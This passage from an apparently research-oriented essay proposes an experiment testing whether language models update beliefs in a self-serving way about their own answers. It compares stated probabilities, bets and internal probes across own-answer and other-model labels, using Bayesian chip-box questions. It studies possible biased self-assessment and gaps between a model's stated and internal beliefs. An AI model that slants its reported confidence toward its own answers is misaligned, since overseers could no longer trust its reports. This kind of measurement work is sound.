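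### An experiment with all four channels

To apply this reasoning, a researcher would need to measure all four channels on the same questions, both when the model has a stake in the answer and when it doesn't. The proposal below combines controls from earlier sections.

Some of the questions should have exact Bayesian answers. Suppose one box holds seven red chips and three blue ones, and another holds three red and seven blue. Someone picks a box at random, draws a red chip and puts it back. The probability that the chip came from the first box is now 0.70, and the model chooses that box. If the next chip is also red, the probability rises to 0.84. If it is blue, the probability falls to 0.50. Either chip should move the log-odds by 0.85, as should advice from someone who is right 70% of the time.

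A capable model might calculate these answers, which would leave no room for bias. *From Prompts to Posteriors* reports that models without reasoning fail to update accurately even in a simple setting, so the researcher could run the box questions both with and without reasoning. The experiment should also include factual questions with an adviser, like those in the latitude study. The right update on these questions depends on how confident the model was beforehand, which the researcher has to measure separately in each channel.

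Each answer would appear under three labels: the model's own, another model's and a third model's. The text and the stated accuracy of the source would stay the same. The third model provides the placebo comparison described earlier. For each label, the model being tested would see favourable evidence, unfavourable evidence or none.

The researcher would then use each channel in its own copy of the conversation, as in the earlier proposal for the Donation Bet. If the model reasons first, all four copies should share the same reasoning. About half the variance in Smolin and Wilder's test came from the reasoning, so generating new reasoning in each copy would add a lot of noise. The researcher would repeat this with several pieces of reasoning for each question, because the reasoning itself may be biased.

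The bets need odds close to even, unlike Smolin and Wilder's, which were worth taking at any probability above a threshold of 0.333 or less. A set of bets with break-even probabilities spaced 0.05 apart, from 0.30 to 0.70, would distinguish a confidence of 0.432 from one of 0.517.

With three labels, three kinds of evidence, four channels and 20 paraphrases, each question needs 720 readings. A set of 100 questions would need 72,000, not counting repeats of the bets at different odds. That experiment would be large but feasible, since Smolin and Wilder collected 24,000 answers from each model.

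The analysis should begin with the control, where the answers belong to other models. If one number can't account for the four channels even there, that supports the sceptic's view of this model, and estimating a hidden shift would be meaningless. If one number can, the researcher would estimate the sensitivities and check whether they are the same for the model's own answers. If the sensitivities differ, the researcher may be unable to separate the belief from the slants, even with a known anchor.

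The researcher would then calculate δ four times, once with each channel as the anchor, and publish all four results with their uncertainty. If δ is clearly positive with every anchor, the evidence for biased updating is strong, although all four channels could still share a slant. If every estimate passes the equivalence test described earlier, any distortion of the belief is probably too small to matter. If the estimates support different conclusions, the researcher should report which anchor each conclusion depends on, instead of presenting one of them as the model's true belief.

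No published study appears to have tested whether one hidden belief can account for all four channels. The closest is *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), which compares models' verbal beliefs with their internal ones while they play games. It measures how closely each kind of belief follows Bayes' rule, using an extended version of a score from Imran and colleagues. The score is the correlation between the actual changes in log-odds and the changes Bayes' rule gives.

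Those beliefs concern an opponent's type or hidden card, not the model's own answers. A correlation would also miss some errors that matter here, because it stays the same if every update is half as large as it should be, or if seeing its own answer makes the model add a constant amount to each update. A test of self-serving bias would also need to measure the size of the updates.

The latitude study would be the easiest to extend because Gemma's weights are public. Adding stated probabilities, bets and a probe to the proposed repeat of the study's ownership control would provide the first set of four gaps.
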